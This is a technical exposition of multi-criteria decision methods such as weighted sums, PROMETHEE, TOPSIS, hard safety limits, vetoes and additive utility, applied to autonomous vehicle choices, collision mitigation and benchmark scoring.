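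PROMETHEE, which Jean-Pierre Brans and colleagues developed in the 1980s, replaces the yes-or-no comparison with a degree of preference. For each criterion, a preference function P turns the difference between two options into a number from 0 to 1. The method adds up these numbers with the weights, then averages the result over all the other options:

π(a, b) = w₁P₁(a, b) + … + wₙPₙ(a, b)

net flow of a = average over every other option b of [π(a, b) − π(b, a)]

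PROMETHEE II ranks options by their net flow. PROMETHEE I uses separate scores for how strongly an option beats the others and how strongly they beat it, so it gives only a partial ranking, as *Multi-Criteria Decision Making in Chemical and Process Engineering* notes.

The result depends heavily on the preference function. *A multicriteria selection system based on player performance* (2018), a study of Spanish basketball players, describes the most popular kind for numerical data. It ignores differences up to an indifference threshold, then rises in a straight line to full preference at a second threshold. The table shows the junction's net flows for this function, with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5 in utility, and for two simpler ones:

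| Preference function | Accelerate | Maintain speed | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any advantage counts in full | −0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5 | −0.14 | 0.30 | −0.16 |
| Preference equals the difference in utility | −0.06 | 0.12 | −0.07 |

The car stops in the first row and maintains its speed in the others. The last row always gives the same order as SAW, because in that case each option's net flow is its average lead over the others in the weighted sum.

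Thresholds make sense for delays that nobody notices, but are harder to justify for risk. In the second row, stopping is safer than maintaining speed by 0.9 in 10,000, but this difference doesn't count because it amounts to only 0.09 in utility. The thresholds also allow rank reversal. If the planner lists two identical ways of accelerating, the net flow of each is −0.095 and that of stopping is −0.093, so stopping moves ahead of accelerating. Each comparison between two options stays the same, but stopping's average now includes two narrow wins over accelerating instead of one.

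### Choosing between unavoidable collisions

*Multi-attribute decision making on mitigating a collision of an autonomous vehicle* (Gilbert, Petrovic and colleagues, 2021) compares methods on a problem where every option may end in a crash. A simulated car is travelling at 70 mph in the middle lane of a three-lane motorway when the vehicle in front suddenly stops. Each lane has one vehicle ahead of the car and one behind. The car can stay in its lane or move to either side, and it receives the speed, position and braking of the other vehicles by radio.

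A simulator predicts how each choice would end. It accounts for the grip that steering takes away from braking, and rules out a lane change if the car would skid, roll over or hit something before completing it. Gilbert and colleagues derived the weights for four criteria from pairwise comparisons. In the benchmark scenario, lanes 1 and 3 are identical:

| Criterion | Weight | Lanes 1 and 3 | Lane 2 (stay) |
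|---|---|---|---|
| Impact speed ahead | 0.39 | 4.01 m/s | 11.46 m/s |
| Impact speed behind | 0.39 | 9.00 m/s | 11.07 m/s |
| Manoeuvre acceleration | 0.17 | 8.78 m/s² | 8.31 m/s² |
| Time to collision | 0.05 | 3.08 s | 2.42 s |

They compared TOPSIS with AHP and with the analytic network process (ANP), an extension of AHP that feeds the results back into the weights. None of the three is called SAW, but AHP here is in effect a weighted sum of costs, since it adds up weighted, normalised values and selects the lane with the lowest total. All three methods rejected lane 2. This was an easy case, since lane 2 is better only on manoeuvre acceleration, by about 5%.

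The researchers then changed one property at a time, such as the mass, speed or distance of a vehicle in lane 3. TOPSIS and AHP disagreed only when the vehicle behind in lane 3 was travelling at 83 mph, where TOPSIS chose lane 3 and AHP chose lane 1. ANP also disagreed with both between 78 and 82 mph, where a subject expert agreed with TOPSIS and AHP. In the benchmark, ANP's feedback raised the weight of time to collision from 0.05 to 0.64, although Gilbert and colleagues had judged this the least important criterion.

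The agreement between TOPSIS and AHP is weaker evidence than it seems, because both used the same weights and simulated results, and the expert also judged from those results. The criteria also leave out the mass of the other vehicle, which affects how violent a crash is. When the vehicle ahead in lane 3 weighed 4,000 kg instead of 2,000 kg, all three methods selected hitting it, because its simulated braking was gentler and the impact speed was 3.8 m/s instead of 4.0 m/s.

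If the car weighs 2,000 kg and the vehicles move together after the impact, hitting the heavier vehicle changes the car's speed by 2.5 m/s, compared with 2.0 m/s for the lighter one in lane 1, so it would jolt the car's passengers more. Three methods can all select this harder crash if none of them includes a criterion for how severe the jolt is.

Gilbert and colleagues call their results encouraging but say the system needs much more development. Simulating the other vehicles' braking took 4.8 seconds, longer than the time left before the collision. They suggest that each vehicle could calculate its own movements and send them to the others. They did not test how sensitive the choices were to the weights.

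### Choosing a response to a cyberattack

A car under cyberattack also has to choose among imperfect actions, such as restarting a component, cutting its network connection or switching to a safe mode. In *REACT*, Hamad, Finkenzeller and colleagues (2024) built a system that selects a response inside the vehicle, because waiting for a remote security team could take days. They reviewed five families of selection methods and rejected game theory as too complex for a car's small computers, and machine learning because of its memory needs and uncertain outputs. They then tested an adapted form of SAW against linear programming, which maximises or minimises a weighted total subject to constraints.

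A response's benefit is the sum of its effects on safety, finances, operation and privacy, and its cost is the sum of its effects on availability and performance. Each effect scores 0, 1, 10 or 100. One linear program maximises benefit and another minimises cost. Both select exactly one response, whose cost must be lower than the impact of the attack.

Hamad and colleagues ran the methods on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer comparable to the more powerful chips in cars. In one scenario, manipulated camera images disturbed the car's acceleration at 70 km/h. In the other, an attacker extracted information from the entertainment system of a stationary car. SAW was the fastest and used about 11 MB of memory, compared with 19 MB for the linear programs, which needed a separate solver library. Even the slowest method averaged about 30 milliseconds.

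Hamad and colleagues still rejected SAW for a fully automatic system, because in the second scenario it proposed responses whose cost exceeded the impact of the attack. For the main response, they preferred the program that maximises benefit. For follow-up steps, such as notifying a security centre, they recommended the one that minimises cost.

This result counts against their version of SAW more than against weighted sums in general. To avoid drastic responses to minor attacks, they chose the response with the highest score below a cap that depended on the attack's impact. But a high cost lowers the score, so a high-cost response could pass this cap more easily than a low-cost one. Discarding every response whose cost was too high before calculating the sums would have enforced the same constraint as in the linear programs.

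The preferred program does little more than this. Since it may choose only one response, it amounts to discarding those that cost too much and taking the remaining one with the highest benefit, which is itself a weighted sum. It also ignores differences in cost below the limit, which SAW would take into account. For example, if the impact is 120, the program prefers a response with a benefit of 101 and a cost of 110 to one with a benefit of 100 and a cost of 1.

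The tests measured the cost, benefit and order of the proposed responses, as well as time and memory. They didn't show which method stopped more attacks, because Hamad and colleagues had not yet built the software that would carry out the responses.

### What agreement between methods is worth

Methods applied to the same decision matrix can largely agree or disagree. Wang and Rangaiah applied six methods to one example with four options, and five of them, including SAW and the weighted product, ranked the same option first. These five results were not all independent, because one of the methods averages the scores from SAW and the weighted product and so had to give the same result once those two agreed.

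In another example, with five options, Wang and Rangaiah compared nine methods that use reference points. Four of them, including TOPSIS, chose option A2, four chose A4, and one chose A1. They conclude that it is better to try several methods in any application.

The even split between A2 and A4 looks like a dispute about how to combine criteria, but part of it comes from normalisation. MARCOS, one of the methods that chose A2, multiplies every option's weighted sum by the same constant. MABAC, which chose A4, adds the same constant to every sum. Neither step affects the order, so both methods are SAW with different normalisation rules:

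| Normalisation | Weighted sum for A2 | Weighted sum for A4 | Equivalent method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division by the maximum | 0.606 | 0.591 | MARCOS |
| Min-max | 0.508 | 0.529 | MABAC |

Different methods can also share a fault, as different normalisation rules can. With min-max normalisation, adding the swerve to the options makes the car accelerate under the product and TOPSIS, as it does under SAW. Accelerating scores 0.94 and maintaining speed 0.88 under the product, and the scores are 0.92 and 0.87 under TOPSIS.

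Wang and Rangaiah list rank reversal as a limitation of the weighted product too, but it cannot occur in the version they describe. If a new option raises the maximum in a column, every existing product changes by the same factor, so the order stays the same. In the earlier example, a fifth option made A4 overtake A3 under SAW, but A3 would still lead by 0.74 to 0.72 under the weighted product. Reversals do occur when the weighted product is used with min-max normalisation, as the swerve example shows.

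In *An Examination of the Effectiveness of Multi-Dimensional Decision-Making Methods*, Triantaphyllou and Mann (1989) tried to find the best method by treating the methods themselves as options. They compared the weighted sum, the weighted product and two versions of AHP. The criteria were whether a method gave the same answer as the weighted sum when all the columns had the same unit, and whether its winner stayed first when a worse option replaced one of the losers. Each method, when used to make the choice, ranked a method other than itself first. The first criterion assumes that the weighted sum is right whenever the units match, which someone who favours the weighted product would dispute.

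For repeated decisions, there is a test that doesn't presuppose any of the methods, because it requires only that fewer collisions and less delay are better. Consider two turns, each with two possible actions, and the junction's weights of 0.6 and 0.4:

| | Quicker action | Safer action | Product chooses | SAW chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | 4 in 10,000, 0 s | 3 in 10,000, 4 s | Safer | Quicker |
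| Turn 2 | 1.1 in 10,000, 10 s | 0.1 in 10,000, 12 s | Quicker | Safer |

The collision probabilities for the two turns add up to 4.1 in 10,000 under both methods, but the delays add up to 14 seconds under the product and only 12 under SAW. The product's choices are therefore Pareto-dominated over the pair of turns. They include a 4-second wait to avoid a risk of 1 in 10,000 on one turn, but not a 2-second wait to avoid the same risk on the other. This can't happen under SAW with straight-line utilities and fixed anchors, because its exchange rate between delay and risk never changes.

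The test favours SAW only if totals are what matter. A passenger may mind one delay of 12 seconds more than three of 4 seconds, and a regulator may object to a single very risky turn no matter how safe the others are. The designer needs a curved utility for delay in the first case and a hard limit on risk in the second.

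## Safety as a limit instead of a score

SAW allows compensation, meaning that a good score on any criterion can make up for a bad score on any other. Speed can therefore make up for poor safety, and a regulator may object to this if it allows even one very risky turn. The alternative is a hard limit, which rules out any action that violates it, however well the action scores on other criteria.

### How saved time can pay for risk

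SAW adds weighted utilities, so a gain on delay can compensate for a loss on safety. Every weight is finite, so delay keeps some influence on the total unless the designer removes it. If some risks are morally unacceptable no matter how much time they save, SAW can choose an action that it should have excluded.

Suppose that the traffic at the junction is heavy. Stopping at the line means a 20-second wait, with a collision probability of 0.1 in 10,000 as before. Accelerating into the only gap has a collision probability of 6 in 10,000. With the usual anchors and weights, accelerating scores 0.64 and stopping scores 0.594, so the car accelerates even though this makes a collision 60 times as likely.

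The weights determine how much added risk a shorter delay can offset. The full delay scale has a weight of 0.4 and the full safety scale 0.6, so saving 20 seconds can offset an added risk of at most 6.7 in 10,000. Adding criteria raises this maximum. In the earlier swing-weighting example, safety had 100 points, delay 67 and comfort 20. If the designer adds another criterion worth 20 points, the criteria other than safety total 107 points, and good enough scores on them can outweigh any loss of safety within the scale. Raising the weight on safety to 0.95 would lower the maximum to about 0.5 in 10,000, but only a weight of 1 brings it to zero, and then delay no longer affects the car's choice.

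Arithmetic cannot settle the third premise. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 specialists in automated vehicles, twelve of them academics. They asked about a car that comes up behind a slow cyclist. The passenger has to be on time for a meeting and the opposite lane is empty, but a double yellow line forbids overtaking. The specialists consistently put safety first, but they were more flexible about the traffic rule and treated efficiency and comfort as things to trade off. Their answers support giving safety a special status but don't establish how much risk is too much.

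### Why a limit is also a trade-off

If saving time could never justify any additional risk, the car would never drive, because even stopping at the line carries a risk of 0.1 in 10,000 and staying parked at home would carry less. The third premise therefore makes sense only for risks above some boundary, such as 2 in 10,000 for a single turn.

Choosing the limit is still a trade-off, because a designer who sets it at 2 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000 accepts more collisions so that cars spend less time waiting. With the limit at 2 in 10,000, the car may take a turn with a risk of 1.99 in 10,000 to save a few seconds, but not one with a risk of 2.01 in 10,000 to save ten minutes.

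A hard limit still has two practical advantages. A regulator can discuss a probability of 2 in 10,000 more easily than a weight of 0.6, whose meaning depends on the anchors. The limit also holds when the score is wrong. If a programmer enters delays in the wrong unit or adds a criterion without adjusting the weights, the weighted sum may favour dangerous actions, but the limit will still exclude them.

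### A balanced option that no weights can select

The weighted sum has another restriction that has nothing to do with choosing the wrong weights. Consider three actions, with utilities translated back into the junction's units:

| Action | Safety utility | Delay utility | Collision probability | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 20 s |
| Fast | 0.0 | 1.0 | 10 in 10,000 | 0 s |
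| Balanced | 0.4 | 0.4 | 6 in 10,000 | 12 s |

Neither the cautious action nor the fast one dominates the balanced action, because each is worse than it on one criterion. Yet no choice of weights gives the balanced action the highest score. If *w* is the weight on safety, the cautious action scores *w*, the fast one 1 − *w*, and the balanced one 0.4 whatever the weights. Either the cautious or the fast action therefore always scores at least 0.5. On a graph of the two utilities, the balanced action lies below the straight line that joins the other two, and a weighted sum never selects a point below such a line.

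Whether SAW is wrong to pass over the balanced action depends on how often the choice recurs. A car that alternated between the cautious and the fast action would average a risk of 5 in 10,000 and a delay of 10 seconds per turn, both lower than if it always took the balanced action. If only the totals matter, SAW is right to pass over the balanced action. But someone who faces the choice once cannot average the two actions, and may prefer a moderate result to one with the worst possible score on one criterion.

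Curved utility functions can allow a weighted sum to select the balanced action. If the designer replaces each utility by its square root, the balanced action scores 0.63, and with equal weights the other two score 0.5. The exclusion of the balanced action therefore depends on both the sum and these particular utilities.

In *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving*, Elayan and Kontar (2026) scored moments of real automated driving in Washington, D.C., on safety, efficiency and interaction. They measured interaction by how smoothly the cars moved and braked. Only 43 moments, or 0.23%, were non-dominated. These averaged 0.92 for safety, 0.94 for efficiency and 0.76 for interaction, compared with 0.76, 0.80 and 0.50 for the rest, so the non-dominated moments were mostly good on all three. These results do not show how often a car faces a choice like the one in the table,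 because the 43 moments come from different traffic situations and no car could have chosen among them.

### Filters and vetoes

The simplest way to enforce a limit is to filter out unsafe actions before scoring the rest, as Furda and Vlacic's feasibility check did. With a risk limit of 2 in 10,000, the car at the busy junction rules out taking the gap, so it waits. At the original junction, it rules out accelerating, and maintaining speed still scores highest under SAW. Risk below the limit still counts in the sum, so a risk of 0.1 in 10,000 scores better than one of 1.9 in 10,000.

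A filter needs fixed anchors to work well. Under min-max normalisation, removing the option to accelerate changed the scale and made the car stop instead of maintaining its speed. The filter also depends on accurate risk estimates. An action with a true risk of 4 in 10,000 passes if the car estimates 1.9 in 10,000, so a careful designer would compare the limit with the upper end of the estimate's range instead of its middle. A limit on each turn does not limit the total risk over many turns, which a later section covers.

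A veto threshold compares actions with each other instead of with a fixed number. Outranking methods use such thresholds, and a designer can add one to SAW. Suppose the car may not choose an action whose collision probability exceeds that of another available action by more than 3 in 10,000. The car then may not accelerate at either junction, because the collision probability of accelerating exceeds that of stopping by more than this threshold.

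A veto and a filter can give different results in an emergency. In the earlier skid example, the collision probability was 20 in 10,000 for braking and 300 in 10,000 for steering onto the verge. A filter at 2 in 10,000 rejects both actions, while the veto rejects only steering. But a veto offers no protection when all the options are similarly dangerous, since a risk of 22 in 10,000 passes if the safest option carries 20. The result also depends on which options the planner lists. If it omits stopping, maintaining speed becomes the safest option, and accelerating is no longer vetoed because its risk is higher by exactly 3 in 10,000.

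The designer also has to decide which criteria get a veto. In the outranking example, the limit on shortfalls applied to delay as well, and it counted against stopping, the safest action.

### Safety first, with the rest as tie-breakers

A lexicographic rule ranks actions by safety first and uses the other criteria only to break ties, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters match. No gain in speed can justify any added risk, so the car at the junction always stops. Calculated probabilities almost never tie, so the other criteria almost never affect the choice, and the car would wait another minute to reduce the risk from 0.1 to 0.09 in 10,000.

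The obvious repair is to treat small differences in safety as ties. Take three actions and a tolerance of 0.03:

| Action | Safety utility | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 3 |
| B | 0.92 | 2 |
| C | 0.94 | 1 |

A and B differ by 0.02 in safety, which counts as a tie, so A beats B on performance. B beats C for the same reason. But A and C differ by 0.04, so C beats A on safety. The preferences form a cycle, so no action is best.

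A program that compares two actions and then compares the winner with the third will still choose one, but its choice depends on the order of the comparisons. If it starts with A and B, it chooses C. If it starts with B and C, it chooses A, and if it starts with A and C, it chooses B. The car could change its action because another part of the software had sorted the list differently.

Measuring the tolerance from the safest available action removes the cycle. C is the safest at 0.94, so the program keeps every action at 0.91 or above and chooses B for its better performance. However, the choice then depends on which other actions are available. If C is unavailable, the cut-off falls to 0.89 and the program chooses A.

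A fixed threshold avoids both problems. The program treats all actions that meet the threshold as equally safe and ranks the rest by safety, so each action's rank depends only on its own values. However, the car will accept any risk within the limit to save time. With a limit of 2 in 10,000, it chooses a turn with a risk of 1.9 in 10,000 and no delay over one with a risk of 0.1 in 10,000 and a 1-second delay. A filter followed by SAW would choose the second turn, which scores 0.97 to the first turn's 0.89.

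### Early experiments with learning agents

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) argue for a softer rule in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*. They start from the view that human values conflict and that nobody can determine an exact exchange rate between them, so they keep a separate number for each objective, in a vector, until the moment of choice. A strict maximin rule would then choose the action whose worst number is highest. Their soft version gives low numbers extra influence but still counts the high ones. They also suggest, but did not test, that a program is less likely to exploit a flaw in one measure if no single measure can dominate.

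Their most successful function, called SFELLA, transforms each objective's value *x* before adding:

f(x) = ln(1 + x) if x is above 0

f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

The function turns a gain of 2 into 1.1 and a loss of 2 into −6.4. Offsetting that loss takes a gain of nearly 600 on the other objective, and offsetting a loss of 3 takes a gain of almost 200 million. A large enough gain can still offset a loss in principle, but the required gain rises so steeply that the function acts almost like a limit.

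Smith and colleagues tested it with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The programs moved around small grids with one reward for finishing the task and another for avoiding side effects. In one task, they carried bottles that they might drop and break. In another, a shortcut led through doors that they were supposed to close behind them, and in a third, a box could get stuck in a corner. The comparison included a plain sum and the best earlier method, a lexicographic rule with a fixed safety threshold. The table shows average scores over 5,000 rounds of learning. Its last column comes from tests in which the researchers multiplied the safety reward by 100:

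| Task | Threshold rule | SFELLA | Plain sum | Plain sum, safety × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 1.81 | 6.54 | 1.48 | 6.05 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 27.09 | 27.99 | 28.76 | 27.42 |
| Doors | 3.87 | 4.38 | −0.47 | 3.95 |
| Box in a corner | 10.76 | −10.29 | −14.97 | 10.86 |

SFELLA made fewer mistakes than the threshold rule while learning to handle breakable bottles, but did very badly with the box. After learning, the best of the new functions and the threshold rule performed about equally well. SFELLA's advantage also depended on applying the curve to the program's estimate of its long-run rewards. When the researchers instead applied the curve to each reward as it arrived, SFELLA no longer outperformed the threshold rule with the bottles and did much worse than it at the doors. Coarsely rounding the values also worsened SFELLA's performance, which supports the researchers'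 explanation that it learns quickly because it responds to small improvements that a threshold hides.

The last column weakens the case against adding. With a heavier weight on safety, the plain sum did much better than the threshold rule on the breakable bottles task and slightly better on the other three, and it came close to SFELLA or beat it. However, the performance score is biased towards sums because it is itself a weighted sum, in which one unit of safety counts as much as 10 to 50 units of task performance. The test therefore cannot show whether some losses should be unacceptable whatever the gain.

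These results are now mainly of historical interest because the grids were tiny and the programs simple. Elayan and Kontar plan to use their surface of non-dominated driving as a reward for programs that learn, but they do not do so in their 2026 paper. Later evidence on combining safety with performance comes mostly from benchmarks built on recorded traffic.

### Multiplying by pass-or-fail factors

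The NAVSIM score described earlier multiplies a weighted average by factors that are meant to drop to zero when a plan breaks a basic rule. *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, gives the original formula, whose weights come from an earlier driving competition. Giving progress, time to collision and comfort equal weight would have left the top three entries in the 2024 NAVSIM challenge in the same order.

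The current version is NAVSIM v2, which Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) describe in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* and which *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) still uses. It has four factors and five weighted terms:

score = (no at-fault collision) × (drivable area) × (driving direction) × (traffic lights) × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × lane keeping + 2 × comfort after past motion + 2 × consistency between plans) / 16

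The benchmark applies this formula in two stages. It first scores a four-second plan for a real traffic scene, then scores further plans from artificial scenes near the point where the first plan ends. The final score is the first-stage score multiplied by a weighted average of the second-stage scores. Cao and colleagues found that multiplying the two stages agreed better with full simulations in which the car keeps reacting to traffic than averaging them did. Results from papers that report only the first stage, such as *CodeWAM* (2026), are not directly comparable with the official ranking.

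The factors strongly affect that ranking. In March 2026, the planner ZTRS made the least progress of the eleven in the table but came fifth with 48.1 points. NavFormer made far more progress but scored only 34.1, because it left the drivable area and drove in the wrong direction more often. In a purely additive score, NavFormer's progress could have made up for much of the effect of these failures.

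But some factors can also take a middle value. A plan that hits a static object gets a collision factor of 0.5, so it scores 0.5 if it gets full marks elsewhere. It can therefore outscore a plan that hits nothing but gets no marks for progress or time to collision, which scores at most 6/16, or 0.375. According to *CodeWAM*, the factor for driving direction is 1 if the car travels less than 2 metres in an oncoming lane within a second, 0.5 if it travels 2 to 6 metres, and 0 if it travels 6 metres or more.

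The waiver for rules that the human driver also broke could hide important failures too, since human driving is not always safe. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They introduced the waiver to avoid penalising sensible manoeuvres, such as briefly entering the opposite lane to pass an obstacle, and to reduce the effect of labelling errors.

Averaging a benchmark's scores over scenes also lets compensation back in. Suppose one planner crashes in 1 scene out of 100, scoring 0 there and 0.95 in the others, while a second never crashes and scores 0.93 in every scene. The first ranks higher, with an average of 0.94. Multiplication prevents progress from offsetting a crash in the same scene, but progress in the other 99 scenes can still offset it.

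Published results on the original score show this pattern. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* compares eight planners. SafeDrive has the best marks for collisions, drivable area and time to collision, but it ranks third overall. DriveSuprim ranks first, with a lower collision mark than SafeDrive (98.6 against 99.5) and a higher progress mark (91.3 against 84.3).

In a second benchmark, Bench2Drive, where simulated traffic reacts to the car, SafeDrive falls to fifth. The cause is uncertain, because the paper attributes the drop to penalties for driving too slowly but also states that the test protocol behind these figures reports slow driving separately. Under the older protocol, each instance of slow driving multiplies the score by 0.7 and a collision with a pedestrian multiplies it by 0.5. Driving too slowly twice then leaves 0.49 of the score, slightly less than hitting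 a pedestrian once. Like a weight, a factor above zero allows a collision to be traded against lesser faults.

### When every action fails

A hard limit can rule out every action. In the skid, braking and steering onto the verge both exceed the limit of 2 in 10,000. A filter returns an empty list, and multiplication gives both actions a score of 0, so an arbitrary tie-breaking rule could send the car onto the verge. Returning to the ordinary weighted sum doesn't solve this, because with the cut-off at 0 it also ranked the verge above braking.

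The designer therefore needs a second rule for this case, which is usually to take the action with the least expected harm. If the collisions would be equally severe, that means braking. The lexicographic rule with a fixed threshold does this automatically, because it ranks all actions below the threshold by safety. A car can also avoid some of these cases by slowing down early, while it still has safe options.

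Making the car stop whenever no action passes the safety limit is simpler but not always safe. *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems* (Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid, 2022) gives the example of a driverless shuttle approaching an empty roundabout. If the shuttle brakes suddenly for no reason, the vehicle behind may run into it. The system therefore needs to estimate the risk of stopping, as it does for any other action.

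### Finding out where limits are needed

Osborne and colleagues at the University of York developed Decision Safety Analysis to find dangerous decisions before a system goes into use. The analysts first list the features of the surroundings that matter, such as blind corners. Next they identify each point where the system has to decide and the options it has there. For each option, they work out what would happen under every combination of what is really there and what the system believes is there. Finally, they write safety requirements or change the design to prevent the dangerous outcomes.

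They applied the method to small robots that deliver packages in a university building. The table condenses their analysis of a robot that approaches a blind corner with an object in its path:

| Option | Corner present, robot aware | Corner present, robot unaware | No corner, robot believes there is one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at the same speed | Hazardous | Hazardous | Safe, but reveals a planning fault |
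| Continue more slowly | Hazardous, perhaps less severe | Hazardous, perhaps less severe | Safe, but reveals a planning fault |
| Take another route | Correct | Safe, but by luck | Safe, but reveals a planning fault |
| Stop and wait | Safe but inefficient | Safe but inefficient | Possibly unsafe because sudden |

The middle column shows a danger that a filter on estimated risk cannot catch. At the junction, a car that fails to detect the truck will estimate a tiny collision probability for accelerating, so the action will pass any limit. Preventing this takes a different kind of safeguard, such as a requirement on the sensors. The requirements for the robots included that they slow to 0.25 metres per second near blind corners and give visible and audible warnings, and that the building's own control system enforce the lower speed.

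The analysis produced 32 requirements. As a check, the researchers also did a full HAZOP, an established method of applying a list of guide words to every step of a process to find possible deviations. It filled 834 lines and added no new requirements for the robots. This suggests that the shorter method saves effort, but the same team did both analyses, on one kind of robot in a building it could control. The shorter method also depends on a complete description of the surroundings, because analysts can examine only the hazards that someone has listed.

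Decision Safety Analysis is better at showing where a limit is needed than at setting its value. Osborne and colleagues note, for example, that the distance at which a robot must detect an object depends on the robot's size, speed and brakes. They leave calculating such figures to later work.

York's broader guidance, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), places this analysis within a process of 31 activities in eight stages. The process leads to a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. One activity analyses the system's decisions. Another defines a "safe operating concept", the requirements and constraints that the system must meet to keep the identified hazards under control. A further stage requires a minimum risk strategy for when the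 system is outside the conditions it was designed for, for example when a car is on a flooded road.

The guidance assumes that "sufficiently safe" has already been defined. Hawkins and colleagues explain that defining it is hard because people may tolerate more or less risk from a machine than from a person, and because the new risks of autonomy have to be weighed against its possible safety benefits. Engineers who follow the process can show that a car stays within a limit of 2 in 10,000 per turn, but someone else has to decide whether the limit should be 2 in 10,000 or 1 in 10,000.

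## Criteria that interact

Hard limits deal with risks that no saving in time should offset. A weighted sum can also mislead when every trade-off is acceptable, because a change on one criterion has the same effect on the total whatever the levels of the others. Slowing from 80 to 50 km/h makes a car much safer in fog but only slightly safer on a clear day. If speed and visibility are scored separately, slowing down adds the same amount to the total in both cases.

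### Correlation, double counting and interaction

Two criteria are correlated if their values tend to rise and fall together. Hard braking, for example, both jolts the passengers and wears out the brakes. This correlation comes from how vehicles and roads behave, not from what anyone wants, so it is no reason to drop either criterion. If the owner cares about both the jolt and the wear, a hard stop is worse in two ways, and the sum should include both penalties.

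Double counting occurs when two columns measure the same concern. A designer might include both time to collision and distance to collision, although both matter only because they indicate how likely a crash is. Suppose she adds a second safety column at the junction, with the same utilities and weight as the first, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. Weights of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25, so a collision probability of 1 in 10,000 is now worth 6 seconds of delay instead of 3. With four such columns it would be worth 12 seconds, and the car would stop instead of maintaining its speed.

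In *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, Abbas (2010) avoids this by separating attributes of direct value from attributes of indirect value. A house buyer cares directly about total cost, but only indirectly about maintenance, which is part of that cost. She would be indifferent between two houses that had the same total cost and differed only in the share spent on maintenance. The designer can similarly compare two actions with the same collision probability but different distances to the truck. If the designer still prefers the larger distance, perhaps because near misses frighten passengers, then fright is a separate concern and needs its own column. Abbas makes the same allowance for a buyer who is proud of low maintenance costs.

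Two criteria interact when the value of improving one depends on the level of the other. In Abbas's example of a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, the best thickness of peanut butter depends on the thickness of the jelly. Deleting one criterion doesn't solve this problem, because both ingredients matter.

### When a sum fits sure outcomes

A group of criteria is preferentially independent of the rest if preferences over that group stay the same whatever the fixed levels of the other criteria. Suppose a car can drive at 80 km/h with no delay or at 50 km/h with a delay of 10 seconds. The designer prefers the faster option on a clear day and the slower one in fog. No weighted sum can match these preferences. In any given weather, both options get the same number of points for visibility, so visibility cannot change which of them has the higher total.

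Each criterion in this example passes the test by itself, because less speed, less delay and better visibility are always improvements when the other two criteria are fixed. *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence* (2014) calls this first-order independence and considers it natural in many settings. Independence of a larger group is more demanding, because the trade-offs within the group must also stay the same when the other criteria change. Speed and delay fail as a group here, because how much delay the designer would accept to drive more slowly depends on the fog.

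The economist Gerard Debreu showed in 1959 that preferences over sure outcomes fit a sum if and only if every group of criteria is preferentially independent of the rest, a property called mutual preferential independence. The theorem applies when at least three criteria matter and preferences are continuous. Eleven criteria form 2,046 groups, which would be laborious to check, but William Gorman showed in 1968 that if two overlapping groups are independent, so are their union and the parts they do and do not share. It is therefore enough to check ten pairs that all have one criterion in common. Even then, Debreu's theorem guarantees only that some set of utility functions adds up correctly, and these may not be the straight lines the designer has chosen.

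With only two criteria, as at the junction, the condition is too weak. The only groups are the single criteria, so it requires little more than that less risk and less delay are always better. Suppose the designer is indifferent between the two outcomes in each row:

| One outcome | Equally good outcome |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000, 9 s | 2 in 10,000, 6 s |
| 2 in 10,000, 12 s | 3 in 10,000, 9 s |

If R is the penalty for risk and D the penalty for delay, a sum requires:

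R(1) + D(9) = R(2) + D(6)

R(2) + D(12) = R(3) + D(9)

Adding the two equations and cancelling the common terms gives R(1) + D(12) = R(3) + D(6). The designer must therefore also be indifferent between a risk of 1 in 10,000 with a 12-second delay and a risk of 3 in 10,000 with a 6-second delay. The Thomsen condition requires this indifference. If she isn't indifferent, no sum can represent her preferences, even though she always wants less risk and less delay.

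Debreu's proof, in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (online edition, 2013), uses a result by Thomsen about three families of parallel straight lines. On a graph with suitably scaled axes, the lines through outcomes ranked equal by their sum form one family. The lines of equal risk and the lines of equal delay form the other two.

Adding more criteria does not always remove the need for the Thomsen condition. According to *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not*, independence is sufficient by itself only if at least three criteria are solvable, which roughly means they can be adjusted finely enough to offset a change in another criterion. Pass-or-fail criteria, such as staying in the lane, are not solvable, so a matrix with risk, delay and ten pass-or-fail criteria still needs the Thomsen condition.

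### Uncertain outcomes

When outcomes are uncertain, adding scores across criteria requires a stronger condition, additive independence. People's preferences must depend only on the probabilities of each criterion's levels, not on which levels occur together.

*Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013) gives an example in which health and wealth interact. A person assigns a utility of 5 to being both healthy and wealthy, 2 to being only healthy, 1 to being only wealthy and 0 to being neither. In a gamble where all four outcomes are equally likely, her average utility is 2. In a gamble with an even chance of both or neither, it is 2.5. Both gambles give her a 50% chance of health and a 50% chance of wealth, so a sum of separate utilities for health and wealth would rate the gambles equally. She prefers the second because wealth is worth more to her when she is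 healthy.

Indifference between such gambles is enough to make the utility a sum. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) gives a short proof that follows an argument by Fishburn from 1965. In the junction's terms, let r and d be any risk and delay, and r\* and d\* a fixed reference level of each. Suppose that a person is indifferent between an even chance of (r, d) or (r\*, d\*) and an even chance of (r, d\*) or (r\*, d). The average utilities must then be equal, and rearranging them gives:

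u(r, d) = u(r, d\*) + u(r\*, d) − u(r\*, d\*)

Each term on the right varies with at most one of the criteria, so the utility is a sum.

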